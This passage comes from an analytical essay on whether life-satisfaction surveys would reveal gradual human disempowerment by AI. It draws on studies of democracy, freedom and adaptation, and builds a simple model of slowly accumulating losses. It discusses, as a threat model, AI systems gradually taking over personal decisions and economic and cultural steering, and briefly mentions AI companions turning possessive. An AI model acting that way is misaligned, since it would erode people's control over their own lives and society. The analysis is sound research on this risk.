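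Most people in such relationships may never reach that point. A survey cited in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) found that 15% of 18- to 30-year-olds who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that played a romantic partner. Some of the young adults the researchers studied said they had learnt to communicate better and to know what they wanted from a partner. Others said they had come to expect too much of people, or were less motivated to build closeness with them. Nobody knows yet how common each outcome is, or whether the people who lost motivation regret it.

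### Imposed losses and chosen ones

Someone else usually decided on the losses that lowered people's survey answers, and the people affected could remember having more control and wanted it back. A worker who retires because his firm is closing can name the month it happened and the manager who told him. Someone who hands decisions to an assistant has no such event or person to point to, and each handover saves him time or worry.

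The model of fading shocks shows how a gradual loss of control would look in yearly answers. Suppose half of any shock carries over to the next year. A man who rates his life at 7 starts to hand one kind of decision a year to an assistant: first his letters, then his money, then what to say to his wife. Each handover brings relief worth 0.1 points. The relief adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2 points, so his rating would settle at about 7.2 while the handovers continue. But suppose each handover also lowers his rating permanently by 0.02 points. After ten handovers the permanent loss is 0.2 points, and he is back at 7. When he has nothing left to hand over, the relief fades and his rating drifts down to 6.8, with no recent event to explain the drop.

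These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the permanent drop in well-being. If it is zero, he loses nothing he would mind, and his answers are right about how he feels, though he still has less say over his life. If it is large, his answers will start to fall long before the tenth handover, as British workers' job satisfaction did when their discretion shrank. A loss of control that someone chooses is hard to detect because the relief comes at once and the permanent drop comes later.

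People do not always notice a loss of control that is imposed on them, and they may notice one that follows from their own choice. An employer's software may reject a job application before any person reads it, and the applicant will feel the rejection without knowing that no human made the decision. The users whose AI companions turned possessive chose the relationship but still noticed the loss. Because surveys depend on what people notice, whether people notice a loss affects the figures more than whether they chose it.

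Choosing to hand over a decision often isn't a loss of control. A busy person may reasonably let an assistant book her trains. As with collective influence, the test is whether she could take the decision back. A woman who has let an assistant write to her sister for five years may no longer know what to say, and she won't find out until she tries to write herself.

She might find out by accident if the assistant became unavailable or too expensive. Her survey scores would probably fall, as the health and spirits of Schulz's residents did when the students stopped visiting. A statistician who saw that fall across a population would conclude that people need their assistants and very likely recommend restoring them.

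## Losing political freedom and influence

Collective influence is harder to study than personal control, because a whole society has to lose it, and no society has yet lost it to AI systems. The closest existing cases are political. When a government takes over the courts and broadcasters and tilts elections in its own favour, citizens lose much of their power over how the state is run, though they may keep their jobs, homes and holidays.

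These cases are an imperfect guide to gradual disempowerment. An authoritarian leader has supporters, who may feel they have more say than ever, and their satisfaction can offset their opponents' dismay in a national average. If AI systems took over government, neither side would have won. But people may notice an authoritarian leader sooner than a slow handover to AI, because his opponents keep complaining about him.

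### Freedom and happiness across countries

In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, Inglehart, Foa, Peterson and Welzel (2008) used national surveys from 1981 to 2007 to test whether whole societies have fixed set points for happiness. Happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. Inglehart and his colleagues attribute much of the rise to people's growing sense of free choice, which they trace to economic growth, democratisation and greater tolerance.

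The link between feeling free and feeling happy is limited evidence that well-being surveys can detect a loss of agency. The same people answer both questions in the same interview, so a cheerful mood or a habit of giving high numbers raises both answers. The freedom question also measures people's perceived control, which can increase even as they lose actual agency.

Happiness may also lead to democracy, since contented people have less reason to bring down their institutions. If happiness led to democracy but democracy didn't increase happiness, a wave of new democracies would include many unhappy countries, and they would stay unhappy. This pattern fits Russia, where people became less satisfied with their lives after the country began to hold competitive elections around 1990. But the economy collapsed in the same years, so this case can't show what elections alone would have done.

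### Direct democracy in Swiss cantons

Comparing regions of one country removes many of these differences. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, used a 1992 survey of more than 6,000 people in Switzerland's 26 cantons. The cantons share a national government but differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote on a law or new spending. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6, mainly by how many signatures a campaign needs and how long it has to collect them.

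Each extra point on this index raised the share of people who rated their lives 10 out of 10 by 2.8 percentage points, with age, income, employment and other circumstances held constant. Residents of Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest rights, were 11 points more likely to give a 10 than residents of Geneva, which had the weakest. Nationally, 29% gave a 10. Unemployment lowered that share by 21 points, but it affects few people, while everyone in a canton lives under its rules. If losing these rights had an effect as large as the gap between the two cantons, a national survey would easily detect it.

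Frey and Stutzer's result would also mean that people do not get used to having influence. The cantons' ranking changed little between 1970 and 1996, so most residents had lived with the same rights for decades.

Foreign residents generally can't vote in these ballots, although they live with the results. Each extra point on the index raised the share of 10s by 1.0 percentage point among foreign residents and by 3.4 points among Swiss citizens. Frey and Stutzer conclude that about two thirds of the benefit comes from being able to take part and the rest from better decisions. But they found that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, even at the 10% level.

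The more serious objection is that language may explain the apparent effect of rights on satisfaction. German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger rights and more satisfied residents than French-speaking cantons. Frey and Stutzer allowed for each canton's main language and found that the effect of rights hardly changed. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data from the Swiss Household Panel and found no robust effect after accounting for language, or within any language group.

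*Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) shows why the effects of direct democracy and language are hard to separate. The strength of a canton's direct democratic rights correlates at 0.82 with its share of German speakers. With only 26 cantons, there are few French-speaking cantons with strong rights or German-speaking cantons with weak ones. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter ran 12 models with different combinations of language, religion and cantonal wealth, and found no clear positive effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction in any of them.

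They also analysed how satisfied people were with the way Swiss democracy works, on a scale from 0 to 10. Residents of a canton with 12 ballot measures a year scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than residents of a canton with one, although the estimate is imprecise. So the question about democracy may detect influence where the general one does not, much as British workers' loss of discretion showed up in job satisfaction.

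Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found that satisfaction with democracy was only weakly related to life satisfaction in Switzerland. People who rated Swiss democracy one point higher rated their own lives only 0.08 points higher on average. At that rate, if a country's average satisfaction with its democracy fell by three points, its average life satisfaction would fall by about a quarter of a point. This may overstate the effect, because the study found no evidence that one kind of satisfaction causes the other.

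People can evidently approve of a political system in which they have no say. Foreigners rated Swiss democracy 0.46 points higher than citizens did, although only two cantons let foreigners vote in cantonal affairs. Some may have been comparing it with the government of the country they had left.

### Hungary after 2010

Most Swiss residents had kept the rights they were used to, so to see what happens when people lose political influence, we need countries where democracy has declined. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project tracks this with its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines fair elections with civil liberties and checks on the government. The scores draw on the judgements of thousands of scholars and country experts. The world average, weighted by population, has fallen by 30% since 2003, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues,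 2026).

People's satisfaction with their freedom has risen over much of the same period. In its World Poll, the polling company Gallup also asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that the share who are satisfied in the typical country rose from 71% to 82% between 2006 and 2025. The two trends are compatible because Gallup asks about personal control and V-Dem measures something closer to collective influence.

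Hungary is the best-known case of democratic decline in the European Union. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reports in *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) that Viktor Orbán's party won the 2010 election and then changed the constitution and laws in ways that let it take control of the country's independent institutions. Freedom House now gives Hungary 65 points out of 100 and calls it "Partly Free". bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* reports that V-Dem classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy, meaning that its elections are not free and fair.

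Hungarians became more satisfied with their lives over these years. The national statistics office, KSH, measured average life satisfaction at 6.1 in 2013, and its *The Living Conditions, 2024* gives 7.1 for 2024, down 0.2 from 2023. The table uses KSH figures for the capital and for villages.

| Average answer, 0 to 10 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, Budapest | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
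| Life satisfaction, villages | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Satisfaction with household finances, Budapest | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Satisfaction with household finances, villages | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Hungary's life satisfaction also nearly caught up with the EU average. In 2013 Hungary scored 0.9 points below the EU average of 7.0, according to Portfolio's *Hungarians are not the most satisfied bunch in the EU* (2019). In 2022 it scored 6.9 and the EU 7.1, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Life Satisfaction in Hungary Just Shy of EU Average*.

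A stronger economy explains part of the rise. Unemployment fell from about 10% in 2013 to about 4% in 2018. If finding work adds up to one point to a person's life satisfaction, as the German panel suggests for men, the fall in unemployment raised the national average by at most 0.06 points, though people who already had jobs may also have worried less about losing them. By the Swedish lottery estimate, even a doubling of every Hungarian's real income would have added only half a point. That leaves nearly half of the rise unexplained. Money may matter more in Hungary than in Sweden, or Hungarians may now use the scale differently. Their answers rose in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, as French answers did.

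Life satisfaction rose by 1.1 points both in Hungarian villages, which mostly vote for Orbán's party, and in Budapest, which leans towards the opposition. This is evidence against the idea that the average stayed up because the government's supporters became happier while its opponents became unhappier. Satisfaction with household finances rose slightly more in Budapest than in the villages, so some political discontent in the capital may have cancelled the benefit of the extra money, but the difference is too small to rely on. Comparing places is also cruder than comparing government and opposition voters directly.

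Hungarians do express discontent when asked about politics. Daily News Hungary's *How happy are the people of Hungary* reports a series of surveys in which people rated how frustrating they found the country's political life from 1 to 10. The average rose from 6.8 in 2021 to 7.1 in 2023 and 7.2 in the latest survey, while life satisfaction was also rising. But losing influence is only one of many reasons people can be frustrated by politics.

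The evidence on whether Hungarians feel less free is poor. Gallup (2018) found that 64% of them were satisfied with their freedom in 2017, compared with 81% of Poles and 79% of Czechs, but a single year can't show a decline. Republikon Institute's *Connecting Personal Agency, Autonomy, and Subjective Well-Being* (2024) claims that Hungarians' perceived autonomy has dropped markedly and that their well-being has declined with their freedoms. But its analysis compares people at one point in time, which can't show a trend, and the KSH figures contradict the claim about well-being. Hungary fell from 56th to 69th in the World Happiness Report between the 2024 and 2025 editions (Daily News Hungary, *A new survey reveals that Hungarians are much less happy*, 2025), but a country's rank can fall because others have improved.

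The gap between democracy and perceived freedom is even wider in Serbia. V-Dem also counts it as an electoral autocracy, yet the share of Serbs satisfied with their freedom rose by 38 percentage points between 2006 and 2025. Part of the explanation is that satisfaction rose across the region. In the typical country among 29 in the Balkans, the Caucasus and Eastern and Central Europe, it rose from 49% in 2009 to 82% in 2025. These countries include both stable democracies and autocracies, so something they share, such as recovery from war and poverty, probably matters more than how each is governed.

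Hungarians lost a good deal of political influence while their average life satisfaction rose by a full point. This doesn't show that the loss had no effect, because nobody knows how satisfied they would have been in an equally prosperous but more democratic country. The KSH figures also start three years after Orbán took power, so they would miss an early fall from which people had already recovered.

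### Lost rights and lost elections in the United States

American democracy declined much faster. According to the V-Dem Institute, the country's score fell by 24% in a single year, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. Nord and colleagues report that the greatest damage in 2025 was to Congress's power to check the president, while elections remained largely unaffected. About three quarters of Americans were satisfied with their freedom that year, close to the 72% that Gallup's *Land of the Free?* (2025) reports for 2024. Their satisfaction had declined earlier, falling sharply in 2022 after averaging 83% from 2007 to 2021.

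Gallup was surveying Americans in May 2022 when the press published a leaked draft of the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. In the two weeks before the leak, 80% of women were satisfied with their freedom, compared with 68% in the four months after it. The share of satisfied men barely changed, from 75% to 77%. Women's satisfaction was 69% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, so there is no sign that they adapted within two years.

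This is the clearest evidence that people notice the loss of a legal right and go on minding it. The size of the drop is uncertain because few women can have answered in the short period before the leak. Inflation and other worries of 2022 should have affected men too, so they probably don't explain the drop. However, the right concerns women's own bodies, so it is closer to personal control than to collective influence. Gallup's question here was also about freedom, so the result doesn't show whether the women's life satisfaction fell.

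Partisan mood can change the answers just as much. Between 2016 and 2017, the share of Americans satisfied with their freedom rose from 75% to 87%, with no comparable expansion of their rights. Over that period, Donald Trump became president and the stock market rose. In 2016, 90% of people who approved of the country's leadership were satisfied with their freedom, compared with 67% of those who disapproved. Partisan mood may also explain part of the reaction to Dobbs, since satisfaction fell most among women who approved of President Biden, from 85% to 71%.

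The jump in 2017 and women's drop after the Dobbs leak were both 12 points. A researcher with only the national average could easily mistake a change of president for a change in people's rights. Gallup could detect the effect of Dobbs because it could compare women with men, but there would be no such comparison group if everyone lost influence at once.

### Feeling free under authoritarian rule

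Some of the highest scores on Gallup's freedom question come from authoritarian states. In 2025, more than 90% of people said they were satisfied with their freedom in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The table gives examples from 2017.

| Authoritarian states | Satisfied | Democracies | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 97% | Finland | 96% |
| Cambodia | 96% | United States | 87% |
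| United Arab Emirates | 95% | Germany | 83% |
| China | 85% | Japan | 77% |
| Saudi Arabia | 81% | Italy | 63% |
| Turkmenistan | 69% | South Korea | 52% |
| Belarus | 58% | Greece | 42% |

One explanation is that many of these people have a fair amount of personal freedom. A citizen of the Emirates with a secure public job can choose where to live, what to study and when to travel, and Gallup asks about that kind of choice. Gallup also finds that satisfaction with freedom is closely related to how people feel about their household finances. In Greece, for example, 70% of people were satisfied with their freedom before the economy collapsed, but only 42% were by 2017. The country still ranks high on measures of political rights, but Greeks had lost money and could no longer afford many of the things they might have chosen to do.

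But personal freedom can't explain every high score. Saudi women were not allowed to drive until 2018. Yet 81% of Saudis were satisfied in 2017, so even if every man was satisfied, more than half of the women must have been too.

Expectations may account for some of these cases. Gallup notes that many of the largest gains have come in countries where people remember harsher restrictions, and the steepest declines in countries where people have long taken freedom for granted. Uzbekistan's ruler of more than 25 years died in 2016 and his successor relaxed some controls, so Uzbeks interviewed the next year may have been comparing their lives with a very strict recent past. If people judge their freedom by comparison with the past, those who remember a freer country should stay dissatisfied.

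Fear is a different kind of explanation because it affects what people tell the interviewer, not how free they feel. Someone who suspects that the interviewer works for the government has good reason to call herself satisfied. Gallup suggested in 2018 that fear and a wish to give the expected answer could explain high scores in countries like Uzbekistan. *Not much of a free world. But at least optimistic*, by Gallup International, a separate polling association, similarly observes that people are sometimes most likely to call themselves free where they have the least freedom.

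If fear were the main cause of high scores, the most repressive states should have the highest ones. Nord and colleagues put Belarus and Turkmenistan among the least democratic countries, yet these countries scored 58% and 69% in 2017. Fear may still have raised both figures, since we don't know what people there would have answered in private. A score near 100% doesn't prove that people are afraid either, because Finland scored 96%.

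Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their views out of fear. They show half of a sample four harmless statements and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am free to choose what I do with my life". If the first group answers 2.1 on average and the second 2.8, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 95% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 25% are hiding their view. The method needs large samples and can't identify which people are hiding their views.

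Fear of answering honestly would be the most dangerous of these errors for a government or outside observer who uses surveys as an early warning, because answers could improve as repression got worse. Personal freedom seems to explain more of the differences between countries, though, because it also accounts for low scores in democracies such as Greece. If people are answering about their personal freedom, their answers may be honest and accurate, but citizens could lose all collective influence without those answers changing.

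### Agency among richer and poorer people

How much a loss of agency affects well-being may depend on income. Carol Graham and Milena Nikolova used Gallup World Poll data in *Happy Peasants and Frustrated Achievers?* and found that agency matters more to the life judgements of people with more means. A farmer who worries about the harvest may judge her life mainly by whether her family has enough to eat, while an accountant who takes food for granted may care more about choosing her own path.

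People stay comfortable in relative disempowerment, and comfortable people's life judgements depend more on agency than other people's do. This counts against the idea that prosperity would hide a loss of agency. But Graham and Nikolova also find that both income and agency matter less to people who report the highest well-being, so the happiest people's answers would change least.

They also find that as people gain agency, they can feel worse from day to day but judge their lives more favourably. Someone who leaves her village to start a business may be stressed and short of sleep but proud of what she is doing. If the reverse also holds, people who lose agency could have calmer days but judge their lives less favourably, as unemployed people seem to do.

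These findings compare people with more and less agency, so they don't show how the same person's answers change when she loses it. They also mostly concern personal agency, because Gallup asks about people's own lives. A rich person who cares a great deal about choosing her own career may hardly care who runs the central bank, as long as she can still choose.

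## Why a slow, shared and compensated loss may not show in the average

In a country like Hungary, average well-being reflects changes in incomes, jobs and expectations as well as a loss of influence. A simple model helps show how these effects add up. It counts the well-being people lose each year, lets part of that loss fade as they adapt, and adds the gains from rising incomes.

### The model

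Suppose AI systems take over a little more of people's say every year. After T years, average life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale has changed by

−D · q · [p · T + (1 − p) · (1 − r^T) / (1 − r)] + b · ln(income ratio)

D is the number of points that one year's loss takes off a person's answer before she gets used to it. A share p of that drop never fades. The rest fades, and r is the fraction of it that carries over from one year to the next, like φ in the model of fading shocks. The discount q adjusts for the loss being shared. If a loss hurts half as much when everyone has suffered it, q is 0.5. In the last term, b is the effect of income, and the income ratio is income at the end divided by income at the start.

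The expression in square brackets is the number of years' worth of loss that people still feel. Its first part grows by p every year without limit, while its second part levels off quickly and can never exceed 2 if r is 0.5.

Suppose D = 0.1, T = 20, p = 0.3, r = 0.5, q = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and incomes double. The lasting part of the loss is 6 and the fading part is 1.4, so after 20 years people feel 7.4 years' worth of loss. Multiplying by 0.1 and 0.5 gives a fall of 0.37 points. Doubling incomes raises the average by 0.3 × 0.69, or 0.21 points. The average therefore falls by about 0.16 points, for example from 7.00 to 6.84. With no fading, sharing or extra income, it would have fallen by 2 points.

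All these numbers are assumptions. The table shows how the result changes when one or two of them change and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | Change in the average after 20 years |
|---|---|
| None | −0.16 |
| Nothing is permanent (p = 0) | +0.11 |
| Most of the loss is permanent (p = 0.7) | −0.52 |
| Slower fading (r = 0.7) | −0.21 |
| No discount for a shared loss (q = 1) | −0.53 |
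| Income matters little (b = 0.08) | −0.31 |
| Income matters a great deal (b = 0.73) | +0.14 |
| Everything is permanent and there is no discount (p = q = 1) | −1.79 |

With the same yearly loss, the average can rise slightly or fall by almost two points, depending mostly on how much of the loss is permanent and on whether sharing it with others makes it easier to bear. How quickly the rest fades hardly matters over 20 years.

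### What the evidence says about each number

D, the drop in life satisfaction from one year's loss of say, is the hardest to estimate. Unemployed German men lose 0.76 points in their first year, so a D of 0.1 makes one year's loss of say about an eighth as bad as losing a job. Twenty such losses would together be far worse than unemployment, which is probably too large an effect for a loss of collective influence alone. By the Swiss figures, a three-point fall in satisfaction with democracy over 20 years would make D only about 0.012. Even if none of that loss faded and sharing it with others did not soften it, a doubling of incomes would offset all but 0.03 points of it. So a D of 0.1 fits a society in which people also lose a good deal of personal control.

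The assumed p of 0.3, by contrast, makes the loss harder to detect than most of the evidence suggests. Men who stayed unemployed for five years still had about two thirds of their first-year loss in well-being, although that estimate is imprecise. Severely disabled Britons recovered about a third of their loss, and Australians with lasting disabilities recovered nothing in ten years. Among the comparable losses, only the effect of a layoff disappeared within about three years. A p of 0.3 makes sense if people stop wanting a say, as Germans who retired from unemployment stopped wanting a job. If people still want a say, 0.7 is a better guess.

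For r, the correlations between Germans' answers in different years suggested about 0.7, and the quick recovery after layoffs suggests less.

The evidence on q is mixed. Unemployment hurts less where many people are unemployed, which suggests a q below 1. But the economist Angus Deaton found, in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, that shared changes in income can affect the average more than differences between individuals would suggest. He used a Gallup poll that interviewed 1,000 Americans a day from 2008 to 2010. Across individuals, each extra unit of log income went with a ladder score 0.41 points higher. When average income changed from day to day, the average ladder score moved by 0.71 points per unit. Much of this movement probably reflected fear and hope about the economy, because the figure fell to 0.33 once Deaton took account of share prices.

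A shared loss may hurt less or more than one suffered alone, depending on the kind of loss. If everyone loses influence over the government, nobody falls behind anyone else, which suggests a low q. But if people see the loss as the start of something worse, q could be above 1.

The value of b could be anywhere from about 0.08, the lower long-run estimate for Germany, to 0.73, the estimate from Swedish lottery players. Deaton's estimate of 0.41 probably overstates the effect of money, since healthy and cheerful people tend to earn more.

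### Whether a survey would find the fall

Suppose a survey interviews 1,000 people now and another 1,000 in 20 years, and answers have a standard deviation of 2. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.09, so chance alone often produces differences of 0.1 or more. A real fall of 0.16 would be statistically significant slightly less than half the time. The survey would need about 2,400 people each time to detect it four times out of five. In Australia, where the standard deviation is about 1.4, two samples of 1,000 would detect the same fall nearly three times out of four.

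Repeating the survey every year also makes the loss easier to detect. If incomes grew steadily, an annual survey of 1,000 new people, using the same question each time, would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting a downward trend. A poll as large as the one Deaton used, with 30,000 interviews a month, would easily detect a fall of 0.16. So sampling error alone can hide the loss only when surveys are small or infrequent.

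Changes in the questionnaire are a bigger problem. In 2008, Gallup asked about politics just before the ladder question. From January 2009 it asked the political questions of only a random half of its sample. That half placed themselves about 0.6 steps lower on the ladder than the other half. Deaton calculates that three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs for the average to fall that much. In April 2009 Gallup added a question about personal life between the political questions and the ladder question, and the gap shrank to less than 0.1.

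The recession was hard to see in the average ladder score. Unemployment roughly doubled, and Deaton calculated that the largest plausible changes in jobs and incomes should have lowered the average by 0.06. Corrected for the order of the questions, the score fell from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. The fall was small because the rise in unemployment affected only one person in twenty. Scores had dropped much further when share prices collapsed, and had largely recovered while unemployment was still high. Deaton concludes that such measures pick up short-lived events but miss changes in material conditions.

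Unlike a recession, a loss of influence affects everyone, so even a modest effect per person would appear in full in the average. But the loss would build up over decades, during which a polling company may well change its questions, and one such change could shift the average by nearly four times as much as the fall in the model.

The order effect also shows how discontent with public life can stay out of people's answers. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, report that people rated their own lives lower after being asked about the direction of the country, but only if they disapproved of it. They were already unhappy with the country's direction, but did not count this against their own lives until an interviewer brought it up. A survey that asks the life question first would therefore miss much of what people feel about losing collective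 influence, while one that asks about politics first would pick up more of it, mixed with ordinary dislike of politicians.

A slow decline can still show up clearly. Gallup (2026), summarising the latest World Happiness Report, reports that the average rating among under-25s in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has fallen by 0.86 points in about 20 years. No single event caused the fall, and a whole generation shared it. It is about five times as large as the fall in the model. Researchers found it by looking at one age group in these four countries, since under-25s became happier over the same period in 85 of 136 countries.

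The decline is good evidence against the idea that people get used to anything that comes slowly enough, but its cause is less clear. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that social media use does not fully explain it. The links between social media and life ratings are stronger in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but this difference does not account for the large drops there. If a loss of agency lowered a country's average by the same amount, statisticians would see the fall but might spend years arguing about its cause.

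### Losing a little at a time

Machiavelli advised rulers to inflict injuries all at once, so that people would suffer them for a shorter time, and to hand out benefits little by little. Frijters, Krekel and Ulker (2023), in *Should Bads Be Inflicted All at Once, Like Machiavelli Said?*, tested this advice using an Australian panel survey that asks people every year which of 18 major events have happened to them and in which quarter. Twelve of the events are bad, such as redundancy, serious illness or the death of a spouse, and six are good, such as a wedding or a promotion.

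The researchers used about 176,000 answers from 2002 to 2017 and compared each person with themselves at other times. They allowed each event its own effect from two years before it happened until two years after, and a constant long-run effect after that. They combined each person's bad events into an index and tested whether doubling the index more than doubled the harm. If Machiavelli was right, each extra misfortune in the same year should hurt less than the one before.

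Once people had been through about two bad events in a year, their life satisfaction dropped faster with each further one. Five bad events in one year did as much harm as eleven that each fell in a different year. The pattern held when the researchers counted only events that people rarely cause or foresee, such as a friend's death or a burglary. Several good events in one year raised life satisfaction roughly in proportion to their number, or slightly less.

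Spreading events more evenly would have only a small effect on a whole population, because most people's misfortunes are already spread out. If all good and bad events fell evenly on everyone in every year, the average would rise by only 0.016 points, which Frijters and colleagues put at about 12% of the total effect of these events. The result for five events is based on only 421 cases. None of the 18 events is itself a loss of agency, although going to jail comes close.

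Suppose the twenty yearly losses in the model all came in a single year. Leaving income aside, the average would drop by a full point at once, then recover to about 0.3 points below its old level within a few years. When the same losses come one a year, the average never drops suddenly, but it is 0.37 points lower after 20 years. The final averages are almost the same, but only the first population has a bad year that newspapers would report. The real drop in that year would probably be deeper, because the model simply adds the losses together, and misfortunes that come together hurt more than their sum.

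A government that cared only about its well-being figures should therefore take things away slowly, contrary to Machiavelli's advice to inflict injuries all at once. This might fail if several slow processes affected the same people at the same time. A family that loses a job to AI, its local hospital and its affordable rent in the same year is past the point where harm starts to build up faster. Frijters and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that people may adapt more slowly after many bad events in quick succession.

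### Which losses would register

Some forms of disempowerment would be much easier to detect than others. The table sorts them by the effect the evidence suggests they would have on life satisfaction.

| Form of loss | Effect on life satisfaction | Where it would show more clearly |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes someone's job while most people still work | Falls and stays down, at least for men | Unemployment figures |
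| A household becomes poor | Falls and stays down | Satisfaction with finances |
| Software decides how an employee works | Small fall, or none | Job satisfaction |
| The law takes away a right over one's own life | Not known | Satisfaction with freedom |
| People hand personal decisions to an assistant | None, or a rise at first | Nowhere, while the assistant is available |
| People live on generous payments from one provider | None, or a rise | Nowhere, until the terms change |
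| Voters lose influence but keep their comforts | Little or none | Satisfaction with democracy |
| People stop steering what the economy makes and what culture values | Probably none | No common question covers it |

In the first two rows, a person can point to an event, such as applying for work and hearing nothing, or being unable to pay for a school trip. The last row has no such event. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which almost all activity eventually serves AI systems, for example by building huge computing facilities for purposes that have nothing to do with people. The shops could still be full, and a shopper would have no way of noticing that her spending no longer influenced what anyone built.

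Personal and collective losses can also combine so that neither is felt. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who cares about a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI system to write her comment on a plan to clear it. The comment does not express her real position, but as far as she knows she has taken part in the decision, and she may be pleased with herself. If a thousand residents did the same, the council would be weighing a thousand opinions that nobody held. The paper predicts something similar at work, where teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone even if what the teams produced reflected human values less well.

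Gradual disempowerment would probably not begin in the lower rows. If it starts with paid work, job losses should lower average life satisfaction early on. The average could then recover as unemployment became normal, governments paid people an income, and the young grew up without expecting a career. People might still have less agency after the recovery than before the average fell, though a minister would be tempted to take the recovery as proof that the policy had worked.

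### If well-being is all that matters

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that people who are as satisfied as before have lost nothing that matters, so a flat average is accurate.

One reply grants that only well-being matters. Van der Deijl (2017), in *Which Problem of Adaptation?*, separates two arguments that critics of well-being surveys often conflate. The axiological argument, about what is valuable, is that people who are content in terrible circumstances show that well-being is more than a state of mind. The epistemic argument, about what we can know, is that we cannot measure people's happiness or satisfaction well once they have adapted. Van der Deijl considers the epistemic argument the more serious threat to surveys. It also weakens the objection, because flat answers do not prove that well-being is flat, as Ukraine's wartime ratings suggest.

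The axiological argument depends on what well-being is. A flat life satisfaction figure is correct by definition only if well-being consists in a person's overall judgement of her own life. The philosopher Michael Plant rejects that view in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025). He imagines a man who decides one day that the only thing that matters is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, so his life could not be better. The next day he decides that the only thing that matters is being King of England, so his life could not be worse. Only his opinion has changed, but if his own judgement determines his well-being, it fell overnight from the highest possible level to the lowest.

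By the same logic, anyone could have a perfect life by lowering her standards far enough, and a population whose expectations shrank along with its influence would be doing as well as ever. Plant expects defenders of the theory to answer that people do not change their minds so drastically. He replies that a theory of well-being has to be right in principle, and that if this one were true, people would have every reason to change their minds in this way.

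The philosopher Wayne Sumner, the best-known defender of the life satisfaction view, adds two conditions. A person's satisfaction counts only if she is properly informed and nobody has manipulated her into it. On his account, a woman who is happy because she doesn't know about her partner's affairs is not doing well. These conditions would rule out some steady averages as evidence that people are doing well. People who had no idea how many decisions AI systems were making would fail the first condition. People whose culture was made up of the systems Kulveit and colleagues fear, which can reliably override human judgement, would fail the second. But people who knew exactly what they had given up, and were content with it, would pass both, so the objection holds for them.

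It also holds for a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings matter, as long as people's days are pleasant. Plant has some sympathy for hedonism. But a hedonist would want to look at daily feelings rather than life ratings, because unemployed people can have good days while rating their lives badly.

A hedonist also has to care about how people will feel in the future. People who have lost the power to steer their society can't correct it when it starts to harm them, so they depend on things continuing to go well, as citizens of the Gulf States did before the price of oil collapsed. Survey answers can reflect fears about the future, as Americans' answers did when share prices fell, but only if people see the danger coming. The objection is therefore much weaker for a permanent loss of influence than for one that people could reverse.

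Deaton concludes from Sen's complaint about contented poor people that governments should not base policy on a measure that is subject to adaptation. He adds that researchers can test whether a particular measure is affected. He reads the evidence as showing that feelings adapt over the long run and that people's judgements of their lives adapt less.

### If satisfaction follows autonomy

People who feel free tend to be satisfied with their lives, and Gallup notes that freedom is one of the six main factors the World Happiness Report links to well-being. A loss of freedom should therefore lower life satisfaction. Gallup's data partly support this, since satisfaction with freedom and life satisfaction have risen closely together in the Balkans, the Caucasus, and Eastern and Central Europe.

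The objection also assumes that people who lose agency feel less free, but often they don't. Worldwide, satisfaction with freedom has risen while democracy has declined. Nord and colleagues estimate that the level of democracy the average person lives under has fallen back to where it was in 1978. Users of AI assistants also gave above-average approval to conversations that could have disempowered them.

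In some rich democracies, however, people have come to feel less free. Since 2006, the share satisfied with their freedom has fallen by 16 percentage points in the United States, 15 in France, 13 in the United Kingdom and 10 in Canada, from an average near 90%. According to Nord and colleagues, democracy in Western Europe and North America is at its lowest level in more than 50 years, mainly because of the United States. This is the best evidence for the objection, since the feeling and the institutions declined in the same places. But the two declines are only loosely related. Satisfaction with freedom fell almost as much in France as in the United States, although the United States was the main cause of the region's decline in democracy. Women and people under 50 account for most of the recent fall in satisfaction in the United States, but not in the other three countries.

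Even a large drop in felt freedom may not change average life satisfaction much. Suppose people who are dissatisfied with their freedom rate their lives a full point lower than they otherwise would. The American drop of 16 percentage points in the share satisfied with their freedom would then lower the average by 0.16 points over nearly 20 years, the same fall as in the model. Deaton makes the general point about income. Differences between rich and poor countries took centuries to develop, so a strong link across countries is a poor guide to how one country's average will change over a decade or two. The link between freedom and satisfaction also comes largely from comparing places as different as Finland and Togo, and most countries will change far less in 20 years than those two differ.

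### If surveys asked about purpose and autonomy

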